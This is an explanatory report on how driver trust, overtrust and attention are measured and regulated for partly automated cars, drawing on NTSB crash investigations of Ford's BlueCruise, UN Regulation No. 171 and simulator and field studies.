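# How driver attention and overtrust are tested in partly automated cars

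## Why does a partly automated car need a test of its driver's attention?

Partial driving automation lets a car steer and control its speed at the same time, often for long stretches, while a driver supervises. Systems on the market include Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise. The driver has to watch the road throughout, notice whatever the system misses and step in at once. Because people find this hard, carmakers fit a driver monitor, which classifies the driver as attentive or inattentive using software and sensors, usually a camera, a steering-wheel sensor or both. Regulators and rating bodies test these monitors, and researchers test the drivers. It is less certain how well any of these tests would detect a driver who begins carefully and comes to trust the car within minutes, or within a few days of owning it.

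### What the system does and what it leaves to the driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, and regulators on both sides of the Atlantic use its scale. The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a British review of 59 academic studies, describes each level. At Level 0 the human performs every driving task. A Level 1 car controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 car controls both together. At Level 3 the car handles all driving tasks under certain conditions, with a driver ready to intervene. A Level 4 car needs no driver intervention within a specific environment, and a Level 5 car needs none in any conditions. The review warns that other labels in use, such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", confuse people about what the driver still has to do.

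The important legal difference is between Level 2 and Level 3. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), an international vehicle rule from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers Level 2 systems, which it calls Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS). It lets drivers withdraw from the driving task only at Level 3 and above, because only those systems can manage every situation reasonably expected in their operating conditions without further input from the driver. A Level 3 driver may therefore stop watching until the car issues a takeover request, a signal to resume control. A Level 2 driver can't count on such a request and stays responsible the whole time.

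Suppose a car on a motorway has handled every event for 20 minutes, including slower traffic, bends and a lorry cutting in. It then approaches a stationary vehicle in its lane, which its sensors do not recognise as a hazard. A Level 3 system would have to deal with the obstacle itself or alert the driver in time to take over, but a Level 2 system has to respond to a collision risk only if it detects one. The Level 2 system may fail silently, staying switched on and holding its speed without giving a warning. Emergency braking may fail for the same reason, and then only the driver can prevent the crash.

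A fatal crash in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024 closely resembled this example. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not write vehicle rules, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in the 26th minute of its trip. The driver had switched between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise during the trip. Another car had swerved around the Honda moments before the crash, but neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. The Honda's driver died.

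The car failed to slow down partly because Ford had programmed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. Ford set this limit because the sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car, causing the car to brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual did not mention the limit.

The driver monitor also failed, giving no alert in the last five seconds before the impact. During that time the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 second, and at the road for 1 second in all. At that speed a car covers about 33 metres every second. The monitor's alert required five unbroken seconds of looking away, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to restart the count. It therefore classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence, although it had issued alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the impact.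 The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction that stemmed from overreliance on the system. The glances were recorded, but the overreliance was inferred from them, since nobody had measured what the driver believed about his car.

### Trust, vigilance and driver disengagement

In this field, trust is the driver's belief that the system will do its job when the outcome is uncertain. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, so a driver can begin to overtrust the system without becoming any more confident in it. The motorway driver's confidence may be reasonable while the car follows moving traffic, but the same confidence becomes overtrust when a stationary vehicle comes into range, if the system can't handle it. The driver learns a lot about how the system handles moving traffic from twenty minutes without trouble, but almost nothing about how it handles stopped cars.

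In the studies that the Department for Transport reviewed, familiarity with a system was generally associated with higher trust, and drivers who overestimated the system tended to pay less attention, monitor less and respond less well. These associations do not establish cause. Evidence on engagement and workload was mixed, and some studies found drivers as engaged as in manual driving.

Vigilance is the ability to keep attention on a task in which little happens and detect the rare signal that matters. The vigilance decrement is the decline in that detection as the task goes on. Vigilance is distinct from trust, although 20 uneventful minutes can harm both. A driver who thoroughly distrusts the car may still miss a stopped vehicle because watching an empty lane is dull. A franker owner's manual might correct a mistaken belief about the system, but it would do little to relieve boredom.

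Driver disengagement is the driver's withdrawal from the driving task, and it takes three forms:

- motoric disengagement, when the hands leave the steering wheel;
- visual disengagement, when the eyes leave the parts of the scene that matter for driving;
- cognitive disengagement, when the driver's thoughts are elsewhere.

A driver may follow the traffic closely with both hands in their lap, or hold the wheel and face the road while thinking about something else. The NTSB distinguishes unintentional lapses, such as mind-wandering, from intentional misuse. Its example of misuse is a driver in an earlier crash at Mountain View, California, who was playing a game on his phone.

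UNECE Regulation No. 171 defines driver disengagement more narrowly, as "the system's determination" that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan, decide and intervene safely. Under a literal reading, a driver whose lapse the monitor misses is not disengaged, and the San Antonio driver would count as engaged in his final five seconds. Anyone testing a monitor needs the ordinary meaning, the driver's actual state, to count the lapses the monitor misses.

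The verb "disengage" causes a second confusion, because writers on automated driving also use it for a system switching off. The NTSB's crash report contains both uses. "System deactivation" is a clearer name for the assistance switching off, whether the driver or the system causes it. Driver disengagement and system deactivation can each happen without the other. An attentive driver may deactivate the system by braking for a junction. In the motorway example, the driver has disengaged but the system is still on, so a log of deactivations would not record the dangerous part of the trip.

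### What "certification" means

Three procedures are relevant to whether a car checks its driver's attention, and people loosely call all three "certification". They differ in who makes the decision, when it is made, and how legally binding it is.

**Type approval** is a public authority's official permission to sell a vehicle model, given after checking the model against a regulation. Countries that apply UN vehicle rules use it. For a Level 2 system, the carmaker applies to a national approval authority and supplies documentation and a representative vehicle. The authority's assessment combines an audit of the carmaker's safety case with tests on a track and on public roads. If the model is approved, every car of that type carries a mark with the letter E and the number of the approving country, and the carmaker must keep monitoring the system in service. The underlying 1958 treaty also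 sets conditions for countries to recognise one another's approvals (United Nations, 2024).

Certification here means that an authority has found that a vehicle type meets minimum requirements. Regulation No. 171 requires a driver monitor that warns within seconds when the driver's hands leave the wheel or eyes leave the road. The approval covers the equipment and the carmaker's safety case, but not the driver. UNECE acknowledges that neither the regulation nor the authority can guarantee that drivers will read and understand the instructions.

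Under the American system of **self-certification**, no US authority approves a car model before sale. The manufacturer certifies, on a label fixed to each vehicle, that the vehicle meets every applicable federal motor vehicle safety standard, and the certification covers only what those standards cover. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, can test cars already on the market, and can order a recall if a car doesn't meet a standard or has a safety defect.

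Even a car that meets the federal standard for automatic emergency braking issued in 2024 could hit a stopped vehicle at motorway speed. The standard will require new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, even a stationary one, at up to 62 mph. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the NTSB notes, the brakes need only activate before impact, with no set reduction in speed. Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, and Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that NHTSA has proposed moving the date to September 2031.

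As of late 2026, no federal standard covers driver monitors in Level 2 cars, so manufacturers have no standard to certify them against. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2020 to develop one and then make it compulsory, but six years later it found no regulatory progress. In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) replaced that request with a more specific one, asking that monitors in all new Level 2 cars warn about short glances away that add up over time and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it. Shepardson reported that NHTSA said it would review the recommendations.

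NHTSA's own work is still at the research stage. A notice from NHTSA (2026) describes a planned experiment on how drivers interact with Level 2 systems that have monitors. The National Law Review reported another study, of a prototype monitor that combines several sources of data, and NHTSA took comments on that study until August. In 2021, Congress ordered a rule on technology to prevent drunk and impaired driving. The rule is overdue and concerns the driver's fitness to drive in any car, not the supervision of automation.

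Calls for federal action continue. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported one in September. In January, Brooks (2026) of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, testified to Congress that Level 2 cars should come under federal automated-vehicle safety programmes. He argued that they had been involved in far more deaths and injuries over the past decade than Levels 3 to 5 combined. Level 2 cars are also far more numerous, so the comparison shows the size of the problem but is weak evidence of the risk per mile.

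**Consumer ratings** come from organizations that test cars against their own criteria and publish the results for buyers, such as Euro NCAP in Europe and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The ratings are not a legal approval or certificate, so they influence carmakers only because carmakers want good scores. IIHS gave the safeguards of BlueCruise in the 2021–24 Mustang Mach-E, the model in the San Antonio crash, its lowest grade, "poor", but this had no legal effect on the car's sale.

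### Better systems, less supervision

In the introduction to Regulation No. 171, UNECE warns that as a system improves, drivers come to expect it always to work and supervise it less over time, to the point where some may mistake it for full automation. UNECE also requires a driver monitor, which looks for physical signs of disengagement but is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

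A better system needs less supervision up to a point, but the safety gain disappears if drivers become too much less likely to step in when it fails. If *f* is the rate at which the system fails to handle a hazard, and *m* is the probability that the driver then fails to step in, crashes of this kind occur at a rate of *f* × *m*. Halving *f* still reduces crashes if *m* rises by half, but not if *m* doubles. Only data can show how much *m* changes, and the evidence so far is not reassuring. The NTSB cites an IIHS comparison of Nissan and BMW cars in which those with Level 2 systems had no lower crash rate than those with crash-avoidance features alone. However, those cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may have changed both *f* and *m*.

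Cars are also getting fewer physical signs of a driver's attention. The original regulation requires the car to prompt the driver to hold the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises amendments that allow some systems to skip that prompt and let the car start manoeuvres by itself. Once drivers may take their hands off the wheel, the car has to judge attention mostly from their gaze. According to GlobalAutoRegs, when the UN working party adopted a further draft, Norway's representative welcomed its stronger monitoring provisions but feared that the wider allowances might bring DCAS too close to automated driving.

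Gaze is a useful sign, and the word "directly" in the regulation leaves room for inference from it. A pattern of long looks away and very short looks back, as in San Antonio, is better evidence of a driver's state than any single glance. But a camera-based monitor can misclassify a driver's gaze when the eyes point forward. In a second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia a week after the first, the monitor recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, yet she did not react to two stopped cars. She had probably been using a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators tried that position in a similar car, the monitor consistently classified a gaze at the phone as a gaze at the windscreen. Alcohol had also impaired her, so the crash does not show the effect of inattention alone.

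A better camera could probably detect the phone, but overtrust is harder to detect because it may not affect where the driver looks. Suppose two drivers, twenty minutes into the motorway trip, are both looking straight at the stopped vehicle. One is already moving a foot to the brake, while the other is waiting for the car to slow down, as it has every time so far. A monitor that tracks gaze can't distinguish between them until one of them brakes. The NTSB cites 2018 research by Victor and colleagues on such cases, in which drivers notice a hazard but expect the automation to respond.

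## How is a driver's trust measured, and when does it count as overtrust?

Researchers can measure trust by asking drivers what they expect the car to do, or by inferring it from their behavior, such as whether they wait for the car to brake or reach for the pedal. Neither method can identify overtrust on its own, because neither measures what the car can do.

### Calibration

The usual account of how trust should match a machine's ability comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which brought together research on trust between people and trust in machines. They use "calibration" for how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. On a graph of trust against capability, a well-calibrated driver is on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. The same trust score can therefore be overtrust or distrust, depending on the car and the road.

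Suppose a driver expects her car to handle 95 of every 100 events without help on any road. It actually handles 97 on open motorway and 60 in roadworks, where there are cones and temporary lane markings. Her trust is sound on the motorway, if slightly low, but 35 points too high in roadworks. If nine in ten events on her commute happen on open motorway and the rest in roadworks, the car handles about 93 in 100 overall. A researcher who compared her expectation only with that average would conclude that her trust was well calibrated and miss her overtrust in roadworks.

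Lee and See would say that her trust has poor resolution, meaning that large changes in the system's capability produce little or no change in trust. It also lacks temporal specificity, because it doesn't fall when the cones come into view. Real drivers show some functional specificity, which is the degree to which a person trusts each function separately. In *Driver acceptance of partial automation after a brief exposure* (Reagan, Cicchino and Kidd, 2020), volunteers drove five cars that controlled both speed and steering. In all but one, they trusted the adaptive cruise control more than the lane centring. Most of the uncomfortable moments they noted came when lane centring struggled with ordinary features such as hills and intersections. Drivers learn something from errors that visible, but not from an undisclosed limit like the one in the San Antonio Ford's cruise control.

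Good calibration also doesn't determine how closely a driver should watch. A driver can judge the car's reliability accurately and still supervise it badly. Someone who correctly believes that the car handles 97 events in 100 still has to catch the other three, without knowing in advance which they will be.

### Asking drivers

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published one of the most widely used trust questionnaires in 2000. They built it from words that people associate with trust and distrust. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust or familiarity, such as "The system is dependable". Researchers usually reverse the five distrust scores and average all 12, so a higher score means more trust.

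The questionnaire's wording suits a person better than a driving system, and it is hard to know what drivers have in mind when they rate a car's "integrity". The five distrust statements also come first, which may influence later answers. Averaging the answers treats distrust as the absence of trust, although a driver can be confident in a car's braking and wary of its steering. Calibration depends on how trust differs between functions and roads, but the statements name neither, so the score tends to blur those differences.

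Körber's 2018 trust-in-automation questionnaire has 19 statements, which respondents rate on a five-point scale of agreement. The statements fall into six groups: the system's reliability and competence, how well the respondent understands and can predict it, familiarity, the developers' intentions, the respondent's general propensity to trust automation, and trust itself, with items such as "I trust the system". Researchers score each group separately, so they can see whether a driver trusts the car because it has performed well or because its maker has a good reputation. However, several groups contain only two or three statements, which makes their scores noisier.

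A high propensity to trust also does not reliably predict who will misuse a system. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people with low scores.

Long questionnaires suit the time before or after a drive, but researchers use a single question to track trust during the drive. Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Designing user interfaces for partially automated Vehicles*, put 22 drivers in a simulator at Delft, where a partially automated car met a series of vehicles merging from a slip road. After each merge, the drivers rated their trust in the automation from 1 to 10, giving 880 ratings in total. Trust was much lower when the other vehicle merged 5 metres ahead than when it merged 25 metres ahead. The merging distance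 accounted for 81% of the variation in trust that remained after the analysis excluded variation from other sources.

Answers to a single trust question therefore shift from event to event, but it isn't clear what those shifts reflect. Kim and colleagues' simulated car handled every merge without failing, so the ratings may have followed how alarming each event felt more than how capable the system was. Asking repeatedly also makes drivers think about the system more than they otherwise would.

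Whether drivers appear to gain trust can depend on which measure is used. Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022), in *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers’ behaviour*, screened 90 people with a nine-item questionnaire scored from 1 to 6. They then gave 20 of the most trusting and 20 of the least trusting 30 minutes of simulated automated driving. On the full questionnaire, the trustful group's average rose by 0.08 points and the distrustful group's by 0.77. On a single item from it, about trusting the system's decisions, the averages rose by 0.60 and 0.95. The difference between the groups' gains was statistically significant on the full questionnaire but not on the single item. Because the researchers had picked people with extreme scores, those scores were likely to move somewhat towards the middle on a second test anyway.

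Several of the nine items also concern what drivers would do, such as delegating the driving when tired or in bad weather. One is about being able to "focus on other activities confidently" instead of monitoring the surroundings. Drivers who answer that item are nearly predicting where they will look, so its wording accounts for some of the agreement between the questionnaire and their gaze.

### Watching what drivers do

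Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can also affect whether a person relies on the system. Every behavioural measure infers trust from what a person does, but at each step something other than trust may have led to the same behaviour.

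| Measure | What researchers record | What else could explain a high reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze away from the road | Share of driving time with the eyes elsewhere | Boredom, habit, a display that invites checking |
| Glance length | Duration of each unbroken look away | Small text or a slow menu |
| Hands off the wheel | Loss of touch or steering force at the wheel | A hands-free system that permits it |
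| Side tasks | Time spent on a phone, reading or eating | An urgent message, or permission to do other things |
| Late intervention | Time or distance left when the driver brakes or steers | Slow reactions, or a hazard the driver never saw |

Researchers have studied gaze the most because it varies continuously and a camera can record it without interrupting the driver. In an often-cited 2016 simulator experiment by Hergeth and colleagues, 35 drivers worked on a visually demanding task while a highly automated car drove itself. Drivers who reported more trust looked up to check on the automation less often, and a rise in trust over the session went with a fall in checking. Hergeth and colleagues concluded that, with refinement, gaze might be enough to infer a driver's trust.

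Manchon and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. Their simulated car drove at 130 km/h on a quiet motorway, where it occasionally met roadworks or a slow lorry. Drivers were free to read, text or play games on a tablet, and technicians used video to record the direction of every glance to a tenth of a second. Distrustful drivers watched the road 43.4% of the time, compared with 28.3% for trustful drivers. Whether a driver was trustful or distrustful accounted for about 11% of the variation in time spent looking at the driving environment (a partial eta squared of 0.114).

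This effect is respectable for an experiment but weak for diagnosing an individual driver's trust. If road-watching in the two groups follows bell curves of equal width, an observer who knew only how much a driver watched the road could assign the driver to the right group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. The groups also came from the two ends of the trust scale, so ordinary drivers, most of whom fall in between, would be harder to tell apart. Gender complicates the comparison too, because 14 of the 20 trustful drivers were men and 14 of the 20 distrustful drivers were women.

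The most recent of these experiments gives the inference less support. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) sat 34 drivers in a Peugeot 308 body facing a panoramic screen. The simulated car had Level 3 automation, and control passed between car and driver several times. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how long, how often and how soon drivers looked at the windscreen, the speedometer, the central mirror and a tablet. Afterwards the drivers rated their trust in the system once, from 1 to 7.

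Trust did not predict any measure of gaze through the windscreen in any driving mode, but it did predict gaze at the tablet. It accounted for 18% of the variation in how long people looked at the tablet in automated mode, and for 34% during handovers. In automated mode, the straight-line effect of trust on tablet time was close to zero and only the squared term was significant. Taken at face value, this describes a U-shaped curve, in which the least and the most trusting drivers both looked at the tablet longer than those in the middle, though with 34 people, a handful at the extremes could produce such a curve. These coefficients fit poorly with Cai and colleagues' conclusion that attention moves from monitoring to secondary tasks as trust grows.

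The tablet wasn't really a distraction, either, because it displayed the speed limit, upcoming events such as roadworks, and how well the car was perceiving its surroundings, all of which a wary driver had good reason to check. The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Of 78 coefficients relating trust to gaze, eight passed the usual 5% threshold, where chance alone would yield about four. Seven of the eight concern the tablet, so the pattern may well be real, but it doesn't show that trusting drivers neglected the road.

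### Does looking away mean trusting the car?

The experiments by Hergeth, Manchon, Cai and their colleagues simulated automation above Level 2, and the drivers in Hergeth's and Manchon's experiments also had another task to do. When drivers are allowed to look away, their choice to keep watching is evidence about their trust. At Level 2 they are required to watch, so their gaze partly reflects whether they are following that rule.

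Kim and colleagues came closest to the Level 2 situation by instructing drivers to monitor the automation and keep their hands on the wheel. Trust ratings differed widely between mild and severe merges, but severity had no significant effect on the share of time drivers spent looking at the road or at the car's display, or on how often they switched between them. Drivers who looked at the display more did not report more or less trust. Each driver's share of time on the display stayed much the same from one interface to the next, so gaze in this experiment looked more like a personal habit than a measure of trust. However, the sample was small, and drivers had good reason to stay alert because they expected another merge every minute or so.

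Inattention can also come from boredom rather than trust. A driver who thinks poorly of the system may still pick up a phone after half an hour on an empty motorway. Manchon and colleagues found that drivers glanced at the driving environment less often as the session went on, but they acknowledge that the drivers may have got used to the simulator. Trust also tends to grow with use, so either could explain the decline, and gaze data alone can't separate the two.

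The opposite error, missing overtrust in a driver who watches the road, is more worrying for safety. Some drivers who crashed with their eyes on the road may have trusted the car completely. A driver monitor can make such trust harder to detect. If its alerts train people to look up every few seconds, their glances reflect the timing of the alerts more than any doubt about the car.

Braking is a better sign of doubt, at least when drivers have a reason to brake. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the eight drivers who braked at least once with every version of the interface reported less trust than the eight who never braked. But drivers braked only in the most severe event, when a vehicle merged 5 metres ahead and the car braked hard, so braking did not distinguish the two groups during milder merges.

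### What a production car could measure

Cars with a camera-based driver monitor already collect much of the data needed to measure trust. The camera can measure the share of time the driver looks at the road and the length of each glance, the steering wheel can detect hands, and the car can log every press of the brake. Software could probably recognise a phone or a book in many cases. A carmaker could also show a one-question trust rating on the central screen, but only once the car is parked, since answering while driving is itself a distraction.

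Other measures are practical mainly in a laboratory or on a test track. Walker, Wang and colleagues, in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, point out that questionnaires can't capture changes in trust as they happen. In 2019 they tested whether gaze combined with electrodermal activity, the small changes in the skin's electrical conductance that accompany arousal, would make a stronger measure than gaze alone. Drivers can wear skin sensors for an hour in a simulator, but they probably wouldn't wear them on a daily commute. Late intervention is also hard to measure on ordinary roads. To compare drivers fairly, researchers have to present the same hazard to each of them at the same moment, and they can't stage a silent failure in public traffic. A car can log late braking on ordinary roads, but every hazard is different and most trips contain none.

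Overtrust is even harder to measure on the road, because the car would also need an estimate of its own capability at that moment. Carmakers have such estimates for some limits, as Ford did for its cruise control, and a digital map can mark roadworks. A car could compare a driver's gaze before and after entering roadworks, using that driver's own habits as the baseline instead of an average for all drivers. If the driver watched the road no more closely in the roadworks than before them, that would suggest trust with poor temporal specificity. It could also mean that the driver had been watching carefully all along, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that gaze may stay the same even when trust changes.

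## How quickly does trust form, and how soon does attention slip?

Drivers' trust in a new system can grow a good deal within minutes of first using it. In several experiments, drivers also watched the road less as they gained experience. Many researchers measure only trust or only attention, and even when both change in the same drivers, one may not have caused the other. It also matters whether researchers measure experience in calendar time or in hours with the system on, because a month with a car may include very little automated driving.

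### The first minutes

In a 2026 experiment in Japan, 55 drivers who had never used Level 2 automation supervised it for 15 minutes in a simulator with a full car cabin on a moving platform. The car kept its lane on a motorway at about 80 km/h. At the end, the vehicle ahead braked harder than the automation could match, and the car issued a takeover request for the driver to brake. Drivers rated their trust from 0 to 100 on arrival, after a five-minute briefing, after a short practice drive with the automation, and after the main drive.

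Average trust across all drivers was 54 on arrival, 58 after the briefing, 69 after the practice drive and 68 at the end. About three-quarters of the rise to 69 came between the briefing and the end of a short practice drive in which nothing went wrong. Trust was no higher after the 15-minute drive, but drivers gave their last rating just after the emergency, so they may have gained trust during the drive and lost it when the car ahead braked.

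Each driver had received one of three briefings. The first told drivers only that the car can drive itself but that they must monitor the road and take over when an alert sounds. The second explained how the car's cameras detect other vehicles and why poor images make the system less accurate. The third concentrated on the system's operating limits, especially in rain and fog. Trust rose by 9.5 points in the first group, 13.3 in the second and 19.5 in the third. Oddly, the drivers who heard most about the limits gained the most trust, but with only 15 to 20 people in each group, differences of this size could easily be chance. The second and third briefings also overlapped, since both mentioned bad weather and late alerts, and the researchers didn't check what drivers had taken in. So the experiment is only weak evidence that briefings can't affect trust.

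The briefings did seem to affect where drivers looked. Nearly 12 minutes into the drive, another car cut in, and the researchers analysed 24 seconds of gaze around that event. Drivers who had learned how the system works spent longer looking at its display than either of the other groups. They also responded fastest to the takeover request, with a median of 2.1 seconds, against 2.8 for those who had learned the system's limits and 2.7 for the minimum group. Only the difference between 2.1 and 2.8 seconds was statistically significant. The briefings made no clear difference to how consistently drivers looked back at the road after checking a mirror.

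The evidence on attention is weaker than the evidence on trust. After the emergency, drivers estimated how much of the automated drive they had spent thinking about things unrelated to driving. The group averages ranged from 28% to 39%, a difference that could be due to chance. Drivers whose trust had risen more tended to report more mind-wandering, but the correlation was only 0.30, so growth in trust accounted for about 9% of the variation. Drivers may also have come to trust the car more because they had daydreamed without coming to harm. Because drivers estimated their mind-wandering only once, the experiment can't show whether their attention fell as their trust rose.

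Trust can also drop quickly when the automation fails, then recover soon after. Researchers at Ulm University put 31 people, with an average age of 24, in a simulated Level 3 car that overtook other vehicles by itself while they played Tetris on a tablet. After each of seven events, usually an overtaking manoeuvre, the researchers paused the simulation and measured trust on a seven-point scale. In the group whose car worked throughout, average trust rose from 4.9 to 5.7. In the other group, the car malfunctioned halfway through the drive, gave a warning and stopped at the side of the road. Average trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1, but returned to 5.7 after the next overtaking manoeuvre and reached 6.0 by the seventh rating.

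Recovery was less clear after takeover requests. Trust dipped after the first request and then recovered. After a second request near the end of the drive, it fell in both groups and was still down at the final rating. The drive ended too soon to show whether it would have recovered.

In a second experiment with 47 people, the Ulm researchers told some of them beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and had them practise the safe stop. When the malfunction came, trust fell by about 0.5 points in the unprepared group and by less than 0.1 in the prepared group. The two groups had only 11 and 12 members, and because the explanation and the practice were given together, it is hard to tell which helped.

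The car announced each malfunction and stopped safely, which gave people some reason to go on trusting it, so the quick recovery in trust doesn't prove overtrust. A silent failure gives no such reassurance, and a driver who doesn't notice one learns nothing from it. The Ulm researchers did not record where drivers looked, so their results show in detail how trust changed, but not whether attention changed with it.

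Attention changed within minutes on a real motorway near Munich. In *How Long Does It Take to Relax?*, Omozik, Yang and colleagues simulated Level 3 automation by hiding a human driver behind a two-way mirror in the back of the car. They told participants they did not have to monitor the system. Among the 27 people whose drives they could analyse, the share sitting in a loose posture, with their feet away from the pedals, rose from 44% to 93%. They also recorded each person's longest look away from the road in every minute. The median was zero during a two-minute introduction and 4 seconds after 11 minutes of automated driving.

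Omozik and colleagues concluded that people took about ten minutes to get used to the system. Participants interviewed afterwards put it at a little over six minutes on average, and their individual answers did not correlate with when their posture and gaze had relaxed. People may be poor judges of when they stopped paying attention, or they may have felt at ease before or after it showed. Either way, a researcher relying on the interviews would have mistimed the change in behaviour for many participants.

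### From one drive to the next

Trust tends to rise in smaller and smaller steps over repeated drives. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) studied 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control (ACC), which manages speed and following distance but not steering. Each driver read the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times within two months. Their trust followed the power law of learning and levelled off after the fifth drive, or 185 km and about three and a half hours of driving.

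Under a power law of learning, early practice brings large gains and later practice brings ever smaller ones. Applied to trust, it can take the form

*T*(*n*) = *a* − *b*/*n*^*c*

where *T*(*n*) is trust after drive *n*, *a* is the level that trust approaches, *b* is how far below that level it stands after the first drive, and *c* sets how quickly the gap closes.

Suppose a driver's trust on a seven-point scale is 6 − 2/*n* after the *n*th drive. Over the first five drives, the ratings are 4, 5, 5.3, 5.5 and 5.6. The largest increase, a full point, comes between the first and second ratings, while the fifth drive adds only 0.1. The gap to 6 halves each time the number of drives doubles, so trust is only 5.8 after the tenth drive.

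Test results therefore depend heavily on when trust is measured. A researcher who followed this driver from the fifth drive to the tenth would see a rise of 0.2 and might conclude that trust hardly changes with use. One who tested only after the first drive would record a trust of 4 and miss most of the later change.

The formula has no value for zero drives, so researchers have to measure separately what a driver expects before using the system. Those expectations may be too high. Walker et al. (2018) asked people how much they trusted Level 2 cars before driving them on the road, immediately afterwards and two weeks later. Participants tended to overestimate the cars before the drive, and their trust scores changed considerably after it.

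Trust that has levelled off can still turn into overtrust. Beggiato and colleagues found that drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about but never experienced. The driver in the invented example might read in the manual that the car does not brake for stationary vehicles, then complete ten drives without meeting one. Her trust barely changes after the fifth drive, but by the tenth she may have forgotten this limitation, and a general trust questionnaire would not show that she had.

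Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, also describes a simulator experiment on how the first description of a system affects later trust. Over six weeks, 51 people each made three 56 km drives with identical adaptive cruise control. A third had read a correct description of the system, another third had read an idealised one that left out its problems, and the rest had read one that included problems that never occurred.

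Trust grew steadily in the correctly informed group. It also grew among those who had read about problems that did not exist, though from a lower starting point. In the group given an idealised description, trust fell steadily and did not recover.

The initial description mattered here, whereas the briefings in the Japanese experiment made no clear difference to trust. A likely reason is that Beggiato's drivers met the limits, while the simulated motorway in Japan had none of the rain or fog that the briefings warned about. Beggiato's drivers saw the description confirmed if they had read about a limit, and were unpleasantly surprised if they hadn't. They also met the same problems again on later drives, which may explain the difference from Ulm, where trust recovered after a single malfunction.

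In this experiment, trust also rose without a general loss of attention. The drivers worked on a visual task throughout, and Beggiato took slower work on it as a sign that they were expecting trouble on the road. Correctly informed drivers slowed down on the task when a situation arose that the system might not handle, even though their trust was growing. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had met the problem once. Those who had read about non-existent problems were already less alert to them by the second drive. However, all the drivers were still steering, which may have kept them more involved than a Level 2 driver would be.

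Large, Burnett and colleagues, in *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour* (2019), measured trust and gaze over a working week. Their 49 participants made a simulated commute of about 30 minutes on each of the five days, with Level 3 automation for roughly 20 minutes. They could bring anything they wanted to do in the car, and more than 80% used a phone.

On Monday, participants spent about a third of the automated time looking at the road. By Friday this had fallen to less than a fifth, a statistically significant decline over the week. Trust began at 5.4 on a seven-point scale and was highest on Friday, but the day-by-day comparisons showed a significant rise only from Tuesday, not from Monday. Large and colleagues reported how the group averages changed, but not whether the people who gained the most trust also looked away the most, so the two trends may have involved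 different people.

On Thursday, the simulated car requested an emergency takeover because of bad weather, giving 10 seconds' notice instead of the usual 60. Trust did not fall that day or the next. As the week went on, participants watched the road less during automation but steered more steadily after taking over. They may just have been getting better at driving the simulator, but the result suggests that less attention to the road doesn't always mean worse performance on the task that researchers set. This result applies only to takeovers that the car requests.

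### Weeks with a borrowed car

The evidence on Level 2 use over several weeks comes from ordinary roads. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent two 2017 Volvo S90 saloons to volunteers in the Boston area for four weeks per volunteer and filmed them driving. The cars had Pilot Assist, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. Drivers were supposed to keep their hands on the wheel, and the car reminded them when a sensor in the steering detected no hands for some time. The volunteers could use the system as much or as little as they liked.

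*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) covers the first ten drivers. It counts drivers as disengaged when they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel. Disengagement was more likely with Pilot Assist than in manual driving, but only in the last two weeks.

According to a correction in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the same ten drivers, suggests that this figure actually compares Pilot Assist with manual driving. It reports odds, the share of time with both hands off the wheel divided by the share with at least one hand on it. In the last two weeks,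 the odds with Pilot Assist were 17.4 times those in manual driving and 9.6 times those with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks.

Both ratios are large partly because the behaviour was rare to begin with. Drivers went from having both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their time using Pilot Assist to 6.2%. The estimates are also very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 17.4 runs from 3.4 to 88.

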